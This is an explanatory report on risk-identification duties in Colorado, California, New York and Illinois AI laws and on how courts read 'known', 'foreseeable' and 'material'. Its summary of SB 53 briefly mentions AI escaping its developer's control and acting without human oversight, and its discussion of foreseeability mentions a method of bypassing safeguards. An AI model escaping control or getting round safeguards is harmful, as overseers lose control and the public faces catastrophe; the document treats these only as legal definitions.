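# Known or Reasonably Foreseeable Risk Duties in US State AI Laws

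## Which state laws require companies to identify AI risks, and what do their key words mean?

Colorado, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires companies to find out, or at least to disclose, what harm their artificial intelligence (AI) systems might do. Because no legislature can list every such harm in advance, the states described the risks in general terms and left companies, and eventually courts, to decide which risks fit.

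The first of these laws, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required companies to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination. In 2025 California's legislature chose a different phrase, "a foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, which New York and Illinois adopted. Because Colorado used "or", a company had to deal with the risks it knew about and also with those it had missed but ought to have seen. California used "and", so a risk must be both foreseeable and material to meet the definition. The Act that replaces Colorado's 2024 law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), refers only to "known risks".

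### Two families of law

The two Colorado Acts concern decisions about individual people. If a software company sells a hospital a program that ranks applicants for nursing posts, the software company is the "developer" and the hospital is the "deployer". The 2024 Act covered both if they did business in Colorado and the program made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This meant a decision with a significant effect on a person's access to education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what the person pays for them. The relevant harm was "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

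The 2024 Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some of the paperwork, on certain conditions, but not from the basic duty of care. The 2026 Act still covers developers and deployers, but it covers a narrower range of technology. It applies where the output of an automated system "materially influences" a decision about a person, and it leaves legal services off the list of covered decisions.

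The California, New York and Illinois laws instead cover catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might help to cause. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online collection of AI laws, contains the definition that the other two states adopted. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer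 or user.

These laws cover few companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also assess catastrophic risks and publish its method for doing so. The California legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

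One company can have duties under more than one family of laws. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applicants has no duties under the frontier laws, because it has not trained a model. The company that trained the model has those duties, and it may also be a developer under Colorado's 2026 Act if it markets the model for lending decisions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) repeats California's risk phrase and its thresholds for harm, computing power and revenue in its definitions, found in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) do the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core regulatory template and notes that Illinois added an independent audit requirement.

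### The five statutes and their dates

| Statute | Signed | Takes effect | Status in December 2026 | Risk phrase | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Colorado Act (SB 24-205) | May 17, 2024 | Duties due February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | Repeal signed May 14, 2026, before the duties were due | "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" | Attorney General |
| 2026 Colorado Act (SB 26-189) | May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force, apart from a few provisions, mainly on rule-making | "known risks" | Attorney General |
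| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | In force | "foreseeable and material risk" | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025; rewritten in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force | "foreseeable and material risk" | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Not yet in force | "foreseeable and material risk" | Attorney General; a state agency for missing disclosure filings |

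The Colorado General Assembly's summary page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists February 1, 2026 as the start date for the 2024 duties. A later bill moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to Plural Policy's summary, *SB 25B-004* (2025). The governor signed the repeal about six weeks before the new date, but the repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, and no clause of the 2026 Act suspends the old duties for the six months in between. Despite those six months, National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) treats the original as a law that never came into operation, which is clearly the substance of the legislature's change.

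New York's entry has two dates because the legislature in effect passed the RAISE Act twice. The later bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, repeals the article enacted in 2025 and replaces it with a new one. Here, "RAISE Act" means the new article.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file with the state a short disclosure statement naming the company, its owners and its contacts. The duty to write and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks starts a year later.

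### What the legal words mean

None of the five statutes defines "known", "foreseeable" or "material" when describing a risk. The words come from older areas of law, such as negligence (the law of carelessness that injures others), where courts have developed tests for them.

A person has *actual knowledge* of something when they are aware of it. If a tenant reports a loose stair to the landlord, the landlord has actual knowledge of it from that moment. In the two Colorado Acts, a "known" risk most naturally means one the company was actually aware of.

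*Constructive knowledge* is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who did not have it but should have. If nobody reports a rotten stair, but it has been visibly rotten for a year and the landlord has never looked, a court may treat the landlord as having known. Legislatures often signal this standard with the words "knows or reasonably should know". Colorado's 2026 Act uses both actual and constructive knowledge. A component maker does not count as a developer if another company builds the component into a decision system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A software update counts as a "material update" if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that it is likely to change the system's results in a way relevant to its intended use. Ignorance can therefore protect the component maker, but not a developer who was careless about an update. About a page later, the Act refers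 to plain "known risks", without "should know", which is some evidence that the legislature meant actual awareness there.

A *reasonably foreseeable* risk is one that a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated, whether or not the company itself did. If a shopkeeper mops the floor and puts out no warning sign, a customer's fall is reasonably foreseeable even if the shopkeeper never considered it, because any sensible shopkeeper would have. The idea overlaps with constructive knowledge, but constructive knowledge concerns something that already exists, such as the rotten stair, while foreseeability concerns something that has not happened yet. California's phrase omits "reasonably", but it is hard to see how a court could decide what was foreseeable without asking what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

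A risk is *material* if it is significant enough to matter to the decision in question. A cellar that floods every spring would be material to someone buying a house, but a squeaking hinge would not. The three frontier laws leave open how large or how likely a catastrophe must be for its risk to be material. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" instead, which appears to set a lower threshold, since a risk can be more than trivial and still too slight to change anyone's decision. Colorado's 2026 Act defines "materially influence" to require that the system's output be more than a negligible factor in the decision and affect its outcome. That definition concerns the weight of a computer's output in a decision, so it should not be applied to the size of a risk.

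*Reasonable care* means the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A driver who slows down in heavy rain may have taken reasonable care even if the car skids, because the standard applies to the driving, not the result. Colorado's 2024 Act used this standard, so a discriminatory outcome would not by itself have proved that a company had broken its duty of care.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that a court must accept unless the other side disproves it. For example, courts commonly presume that a correctly addressed and stamped letter arrived, but the addressee can present evidence that it did not. Under the 2024 Act, if a company had met the Act's detailed requirements and any rules the attorney general added, the court would have presumed that the company had used reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to show otherwise.

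An *affirmative defense* is a reason why the defendant should win even if the accusation is true, and the defendant usually has to prove it. For example, a customer sued over an unpaid loan might admit to the loan but produce a receipt for its repayment. The 2024 Act offered this kind of defense to companies that had discovered and corrected a violation themselves through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review. The company also had to be following a recognized risk-management framework, and it had to prove all of this. Unlike the presumption, which would have helped a company that had done everything on the list, the defense would have helped a company that had violated the Act and then fixed the problem.

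### What a company must do about a risk

A clear description of a risk doesn't settle what the company must do about it. The law might require the landlord in the earlier example to inspect the stairs, warn tenants about a loose one, repair it, or pay the hospital bill of a tenant who falls. These are separate duties: to look for a risk, disclose it, reduce it, and pay for the harm. A legislature can impose any of them without the others, and the five statutes combine them differently.

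Colorado's 2024 Act explicitly required most deployers to look for risks, by completing an impact assessment at least once a year that analyzed whether the system posed any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. SB 53 requires something similar less directly. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, opens in nearly the same words. Both laws require an assessment but let the company design it. Colorado's 2026 Act has no comparable duty to search. A developer must pass on the risks it knows of, but it will know of few if it has tested very little.

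Disclosure is the duty common to all five laws, though the audience varies. Under the 2026 Colorado Act, the developer must give the deployer the information it needs to use the system properly; *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, describes this as technical documentation. The 2024 Act would also have required a public statement on the developer's website and a report to the attorney general within 90 days of the developer learning that its system had probably caused discrimination. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of such models.

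Fewer laws require companies to reduce risks than to identify them. The 2024 Colorado Act directly imposed such a duty by requiring reasonable care to protect consumers. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it applies mitigations, meaning measures that make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and to follow that description. It does not specify how far the risk must be reduced. The California legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and New York's legislature made a similar point, but both put it in their opening statements of purpose rather than among the duties.

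None of the five laws sets up compensation for people injured by an AI system. A company that breaks SB 53 can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General recovers in court. The Illinois law and both Colorado Acts expressly state that they create no private right to sue over a violation. The statutes leave older law in force. The RAISE Act, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and Colorado's 2026 Act refers by name to the state's anti-discrimination statute and to product liability law. A job applicant in Denver rejected by a biased program would have to sue under the anti-discrimination statute and prove what it requires.

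## How do courts decide whether a risk was known, foreseeable or material?

As of December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted "known", "foreseeable" or "material" in a state AI law. Courts have had little occasion to, since only SB 53 is in force. The first court to do so will have to borrow tests from older cases about unreported bank withdrawals, copied deep fryers and secret merger talks. Many of those decisions are federal, and a state court need not follow them when interpreting its own state's statute.

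### Known

A company can know something only through people. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts a 1909 Supreme Court ruling that courts could charge a corporation with the knowledge of agents acting within their authority. The agent need not be senior. If a tester at a software company finds while doing her job that a hiring program marks down older applicants, the company ordinarily knows it too, even if her report never reaches an executive. Courts generally make an exception for an employee who is working against the company, for instance by defrauding it. An unread log from a monitoring program is a harder case. Because the rule depends on what people know, the log is better evidence of what the company should have known than of what it knew.

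Lawyers usually prove awareness with documents and testimony. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 federal appeals decision (available on OpenJurist), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at a time, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The government produced an internal memo explaining the rule, a branch manual that repeated it, the instructions on the back of the reporting form, and evidence that an auditor had discussed the duty with two head tellers. The court held that the bank had "ample knowledge". In a case about an AI system, the equivalent evidence would be test results, bug reports, customer complaints and messages between staff.

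The trial judge in that case also told the jury that it could add the employees' knowledge together. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge as they divide work. Suppose one engineer knows that a hiring program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and an analyst in another office knows that most applicants with long gaps are mothers. Neither has noticed a risk of sex discrimination. Under the 1987 reasoning, the company knows both facts, and a court might then hold that it knew the risk.

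Other courts have refused to go that far. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, quote a 2010 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to combine employees' knowledge to support civil fraud claims. The court objected that building a guilty state of mind from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have met produced only a loose kind of constructive knowledge. This objection could matter in Colorado, whose 2026 Act distinguishes "actual knowledge" from what a developer "reasonably should know". Nyquist and colleagues also point out that the bank's conviction did not depend on combining employees' knowledge, because one head teller knew the rule and deliberately ignored it for "a good customer". In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said they did not want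 to hold companies criminally liable for knowledge spread across their employees, but that policy does not bind a state attorney general bringing a civil case.

Under the doctrine of *willful blindness*, courts treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying, and he found none. The Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known of SEB's patent.

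A developer that has never thought of testing for racial bias is at most careless, not willfully blind. A developer that saw early results pointing strongly to bias, then canceled the remaining tests so that it would have nothing to disclose, looks much more like Pentalpha. It is uncertain whether Colorado's courts would apply the doctrine to the 2026 Act. Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, thought that willful blindness was not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

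What the company has to know also matters. The lower court in *Global-Tech* had found that Pentalpha disregarded a "known risk" that SEB held a patent. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because patent law required knowledge of the infringement itself. Colorado's 2026 Act, however, refers to known *risks*. A developer that believes there is a one-in-five chance that its program discriminates knows of a risk, even though it does not know that the program discriminates.

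In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison officials who had failed to protect an inmate, the Supreme Court held that an official knows of a risk only if he is aware of facts pointing to a substantial risk of serious harm and also draws that conclusion. But if the risk was obvious, a jury may infer that the official knew of it. If a Colorado court reasoned the same way, a developer could not easily claim ignorance of an obvious defect, even under a duty limited to known risks.

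### Foreseeable

For foreseeability the natural starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it is not itself law. The *Restatement* asks whether a person used reasonable care, and names three main considerations: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk. The idea goes back to a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe as the basic account of reasonable care in legal treatises. If *P* is the probability of the injury, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of the precaution, a defendant who skipped the precaution was negligent when

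*B* < *P* × *L*.

A risk can be foreseeable without being likely. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left a busy road in Los Angeles and hit a man who was trapped in a telephone booth because the door had jammed. The California Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. It explained that an event need not be more probable than not to be foreseeable, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it in deciding what to do.

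The defendant also does not need to have had a warning. In *Sanchez v. State of New York* (2002), other prisoners had attacked an inmate, and the state argued that it had no notice that he in particular was in danger. New York's highest court rejected that limit and considered what the state should have known from its experience of running prisons, as well as what it did know. The standards in *Farmer* and *Sanchez*, which both concern an attack in prison, differ in roughly the same way as "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" in Colorado's 2024 Act.

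#### How generally to describe the risk

Almost any accident can be called foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how much detail the description includes. If a hiring program rejects graduates of one women's college because a column in its training data was mislabeled, hardly anyone would have predicted that exact fault. It is much easier to predict that a hiring program might disadvantage women, and it is common knowledge that an AI system might produce biased outcomes of some kind. A company's lawyers will prefer the narrow description, while an attorney general will prefer the broad one.

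Courts mostly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and ignore the exact way it came about. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, splashing boiling enamel over a worker. The contractor could hardly have foreseen the seizure or the enamel. New York's highest court still upheld its liability, because a car entering the site and injuring someone was the kind of harm a proper barrier should prevent.

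The harm must still be of the kind that the precaution was meant to prevent. In *Di Ponzio v. Riordan* (1997), a customer at a gas station left his engine running while he was away from his car, and the car rolled into another customer. Attendants were supposed to make drivers switch off their engines because of the danger of fire. The same court held that the station was not liable, since a rolling car was a different kind of hazard.

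California courts describe the risk at two levels in the same case. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and another motorist veered off the road, hit the truck and died. To decide whether drivers owe any duty of care in such a situation, the judge considers the general question of whether stopping beside a freeway creates a risk of collision. The jury then decides whether this driver was careless to stop at this spot, and may consider all the details. The *Restatement*'s commentary gives no rule for choosing the right level and leaves hard cases largely to the jury's common sense.

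The AI statutes partly define the harm that must be foreseeable. SB 53 lists the kinds of catastrophe that count, so a court need not decide whether "harm from AI" is too broad a category. It would still have to decide whether the risk a developer must foresee is that its model could help someone make a nerve agent or that a particular method of bypassing the safeguards would work. *Derdiarian* points toward the first, broader description.

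Colorado's phrases leave more room for argument about how specifically a risk must be described. Every developer knows that AI systems can discriminate, but a document containing only that warning would be useless to the hospital or bank that received it. The 2026 Act requires developers to tell deployers about known risks so that they can use a system properly. The sensible reading is therefore that the description should be specific enough for the deployer to act on, such as "the program ranks applicants with career breaks lower". No court has adopted that reading, but it follows from the purpose of the duty.

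#### Does "reasonably" add anything?

The three frontier laws refer to "foreseeable" risks, without Colorado's qualifier "reasonably". Read literally, "foreseeable" covers any risk that somebody could foresee, so a prosecutor might argue that it includes any catastrophe discussed in a research paper. On that reading, adding "reasonably" would exclude far-fetched risks.

Courts in negligence cases rarely read "foreseeable" literally. Judge Cardozo, in New York's *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), tied the duty of care to the risk "reasonably to be perceived", and *Bigbee* explains "foreseeability", without the modifier "reasonably", by reference to the reasonably thoughtful person. The term was also familiar to all three legislatures. When Kamin and Rachlinski searched state codes in the 1990s for "foreseeable" and related words, they found them in 193 California statutes, 89 in New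 York and 68 in Illinois. A legislature that uses such an established term probably wants its established meaning. "Reasonably" therefore seems to add little more than emphasis, and in the frontier laws the word "material" can exclude remote risks.

### Material

As well as "important to the decision", "material" can simply mean "substantial".

Securities law has the best-developed version of the first meaning. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned what shareholders should have been told before voting on the sale of their company's assets. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important, partly because companies afraid of liability would give investors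 too much trivial information.

A closer match for the phrase "material risk" comes from medicine. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a risk is material if a reasonable patient would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding on treatment. The court set no percentage threshold, and the earlier cases it cited are hard to reconcile on numbers alone. In one, a doctor was required to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss, while in another, a doctor was excused for not disclosing a 1.5% chance of losing an eye.

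The second meaning is familiar from contract law, where a "material breach" is one serious enough to release the other party from the contract. The two meanings often produce the same result. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a case about retaliation against an employee, the Supreme Court required that the treatment be "materially adverse" in order to screen out trivial grievances. It measured seriousness by asking whether the treatment might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining.

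The meanings lead to different conclusions when the chance is small and the harm enormous, which is the usual situation under the frontier laws. A 1-in-1,000 chance that a model would kill more than 50 people is not a substantial probability, but a reasonable person deciding whether to release the model would surely want to know about it.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) provides a way of handling such cases. A company had denied that it was in merger talks when it was, and the Supreme Court had to decide when an event that may never happen becomes material. Its answer was to balance the probability of the event against its expected magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss, the simplest version of the calculation is

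0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000.

The expected loss is therefore $1 million, the same as for an even chance of losing $2 million. Whether that is material depends on the decision. If money were the only consideration, a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for $200,000 but not for $5 million. The period also matters, because a developer that released 20 models over time, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of such a loss, would face about a 2% chance of at least one.

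Expected loss can hide how severe the worst case would be for a particular developer. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, an expected loss of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, but the full $1 billion loss would equal two years' revenue and probably end the company. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the full loss would be 2% of revenue. Under *Basic*, courts balance probability and magnitude but do not have to multiply them, so a court could give the worst case extra weight.

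A court should hesitate, though, before borrowing the part of *Basic* that compares the event with the company's whole activity. That comparison suits investors, who care about the value of their shares. Under SB 53, it would make the same danger to the public less material if the developer were richer. Most of the people who would bear the loss have no connection to the company, so its size is a poor measure of what matters to them.

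In practice, the probability will be the hardest number to find. *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) gives some guidance on weak evidence. The maker of a cold remedy had received reports that users lost their sense of smell, and argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance. By analogy, a few alarming test results could make a risk material before anyone could reliably estimate its probability.

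### The effect of hindsight

All of these tests concern what a company knew or could have foreseen before anything went wrong, but judges and juries usually hear about it afterward. Psychologists have found that people who know an event happened tend to think it was more likely, and easier to predict, than people who don't know. This is called *hindsight bias*.

The best-known experiment using a negligence case is Kamin and Rachlinski's, with 76 Stanford undergraduates. They based the scenario on a 1964 case in which ships drifting down a river in Buffalo jammed at a drawbridge and caused a flood. Each student listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the expense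 was justified only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, and the researchers told the students to apply that threshold.

One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing set before any flood, and only 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Another group heard the same witnesses in a trial, after the city had saved money by not hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In that group, 57.7% (15 of 26) found the city's decision negligent and held it liable.

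The evidence in this imaginary case was finely balanced, which probably made the effect larger. A witness testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years (about 8%), though never as high as the new bridge. With the threshold at 10%, a small change in a student's estimate could reverse the verdict. The students also decided alone, without deliberating as a jury would, and nobody told the trial groups that the plaintiff had the burden of proof.

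Still, researchers have found the same pattern in quite different groups. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad that authorities had ordered to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. According to The Jury Expert, 33% of those asked to judge before any accident thought the railroad should not operate, while 67% of those who knew of a later toxic spill found the railroad at fault. It made no difference whether the spill had cost $240,000 or $24 million.

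Professional judges also seem prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. Judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case found that outcome more foreseeable and were more inclined to find negligence. The bias appeared when the researchers asked about the harm that had occurred, but not when they asked whether some kind of harm was foreseeable. Describing the risk in general terms may therefore somewhat reduce the bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan were cautious about this, because judges who knew the outcome may have had it in mind even when answering the general question.

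The largest of these studies, Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), comes closest to Colorado's wording. They published their plans in advance and ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. For some participants the river stays low, and for others it floods the lodgings and kills three people. Participants rated the statements that the farmer *was* aware of a substantial risk of flooding and that she *should have been* aware of one. These correspond roughly to "known" and "reasonably foreseeable".

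In the first experiment, the flood raised ratings of "should have been aware" by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and ratings of "was aware" by only 0.33. In a second story, about a speeding driver, the outcome had no detectable effect on "was aware". When Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the flood comparison with new participants, the gap was narrower and the flood had a substantial effect on both ratings. On balance, the results suggest that a duty limited to known risks exposes a company to less hindsight bias than one that includes foreseeable risks.

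Some results conflict with these findings. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists three attempts to replicate psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study, which started this research. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two more recent ones failed. *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* reports that knowing the outcome raised mock jurors' estimates of probability but did not change their views on negligence. The effect on legal judgments is therefore well supported but not universal, and the gap of more than 30 points in the bridge experiment is unlikely to appear in every courtroom.

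#### Can courts correct for it?

Warning the jury about hindsight made almost no difference when Kamin and Rachlinski tested it. A third group of students heard the judge say that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of other ways events might have turned out, and 56.0% (14 of 25) still held the city liable.

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that such warnings about hindsight bias come too late. Kamin and Rachlinski's students had heard one before the witnesses spoke, but after the judge had described the flood. Conklin warned half of his 132 online participants before they learned anything about the case. On average, they estimated the likelihood of the injury at 41.9%, against 56.0% for the rest. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because no group judged the case without knowing the outcome. The warning may have removed the bias, removed part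 of it, or made people too lenient.

Another remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the injury. Defendants win more often in split trials, but Conklin notes that studies disagree on whether splitting reduces the bias, and that jurors can infer from the trial itself that an accident happened. It would also be practically impossible to find jurors who had not heard of a catastrophe that killed more than 50 people.

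Kneer and Skoczeń had more success with two other methods. In one, they showed participants both possible endings of the story and then told them which had occurred. This made the difference in negligence ratings statistically insignificant, which merely asking participants to imagine alternatives had not done in the bridge experiment. In the other, an expert witness stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. The difference was again not significant, although more than half of the participants then put the chance above 5% themselves. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped much less.

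Changing the legal standard may not help either. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) used a mathematical model and found that auditors who expect biased judges will probably take excessive care. In the model, neither a cap on damages nor a rule punishing only gross negligence was generally a good remedy.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of how probable it was in advance, which is a reason for courts not to ignore it entirely. If a model helped with five serious cyberattacks in its first month, a court would be right to doubt a developer's estimate that the chance was one in a million. One attack would be much weaker evidence, because even a well-judged risk sometimes leads to harm.

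For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the expert's 5% is a risk estimate that it wrote down before release. Such a document would also affect how a jury saw the case. *Jurors use mental state information to assess breach in negligence cases* found that mock jurors judged a harm more foreseeable, and the defendant more negligent, when they learned that the defendant had thought the risk was high. They were less inclined to find negligence when they learned that the defendant had thought it was low. Legally, the defendant's own opinion should not settle what a reasonable company would have foreseen. But an internal memo that rates a risk as high could help persuade a jury both that the company knew of the risk and that it was foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer that nobody write the memo.

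## What did Colorado's 2024 Act require companies to find and prevent?

Colorado repealed the 2024 Act in May 2026, before its duties took effect, but the Act's text is still the fullest enacted version of the "known or reasonably foreseeable" wording.

The phrase "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" appears nine times in the signed Act. Two of the clauses containing it set a general duty to protect people from discrimination, one for developers and one for deployers. The other seven determined what a company had to look for, write down, publish or report. A few more clauses use only "known" or only "reasonably foreseeable", which sometimes changed what a company had to do.

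### The duty of reasonable care

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. "Consumer" meant any Colorado resident, so it covered job applicants and tenants as well as shoppers.

The developer's duty was narrower than the deployer's because it covered only risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of the system. Suppose a hospital bought a program for ranking nursing applicants and later used it to decide which nurses to lay off. If the developer never intended that use and the contract didn't mention it, the hospital had a duty of care for the resulting risks but the developer didn't. The Act didn't make clear whether a use had to be both intended and contracted, or whether either was enough. A developer that advertised its program for layoffs but sold it under a contract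 that mentioned only hiring could have argued that both were required.

The duty of care did not specify any precautions. But courts in negligence cases weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would reduce, and by that standard a developer would have had trouble defending its failure to run a cheap bias test on a program that thousands of applicants would face.

### Where the phrase appears

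The table lists every clause of the signed Act that uses the phrase or a variant of it. It also includes the deployer's notice, which uses neither. All section numbers begin with "6-1-" in Colorado's statutes.

| Section | Subject | Wording | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701(10) | Definition of a substantial modification | "new reasonably foreseeable risk" | Deliberate changes |
| 1702(1) | Developer's duty of care | Full phrase | Intended and contracted uses |
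| 1702(2)(a) | Developer's general statement to deployers | "reasonably foreseeable uses" and "known harmful or inappropriate uses" | None |
| 1702(2)(b) | Developer's account of the system's limitations and risks | Full phrase, for limitations as well as risks | For risks, intended uses |
| 1702(2)(c) | Developer's account of its mitigation measures | Full phrase | "reasonably foreseeable deployment" |
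| 1702(4) | Developer's public statement | Full phrase | Risks from developing or substantially modifying the system |
| 1702(5) | Developer's 90-day notice | Full phrase | Intended uses |
| 1703(1) | Deployer's duty of care | Full phrase | None |
| 1703(2) | Deployer's risk-management program | Full phrase | None |
| 1703(3) | Deployer's impact assessment | Full phrase; separately, "known limitations" | Information reasonably known or available to the deployer |
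| 1703(5) | Deployer's public statement | Full phrase | Risks from deployment |
| 1703(7) | Deployer's 90-day notice | No risk wording; the system "has caused" discrimination | None |
| 1705(8) | Exemption for banks and credit unions | "reasonably foreseeable" risk | Risks from using the system |

The choice of word affected what a developer had to include in its general statement to deployers. The developer had to anticipate the ordinary uses of its system but list only the harmful uses it knew about. If it knew that customers had misused a tenant-screening program to rank employees, it had to mention that misuse, but it did not have to predict every other way customers might misuse the program.

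The Act defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that produced a new "reasonably foreseeable" risk of discrimination, without mentioning "known" risks. The omission made little difference, because a reasonable company would usually notice a risk that another company has noticed. The same is true of the exemption for banks, which also left out "known". A bank qualified if it was subject to a regulator's rules that were at least as strict as the Act and required it, among other things, to mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks.

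Anyone who made a substantial modification became a developer. A hospital that retrained a purchased program on its own hiring records could have taken on a developer's duty of care without realizing it. It would have had to write a developer's documentation only if it passed the program on to an unaffiliated organization. The Act did not count changes that a system made by continuing to learn after its sale or deployment as substantial modifications if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

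### What companies had to look for and write down

A developer had to give deployers documentation that listed the system's risks, summarized its training data, explained how the developer had checked that data for bias, and described how people should use and monitor the system. The documentation also had to describe how the developer had evaluated the system for performance and mitigation of discrimination before offering it to deployers.

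That last requirement assumed that some evaluation had taken place, but the Act did not prescribe one. It set no minimum number of test cases, no statistical measure and no acceptable level of disparity. A developer that chose a weak test and described it accurately would have met the documentation requirement, but might still have breached its duty of care if a better test would have exposed a foreseeable risk.

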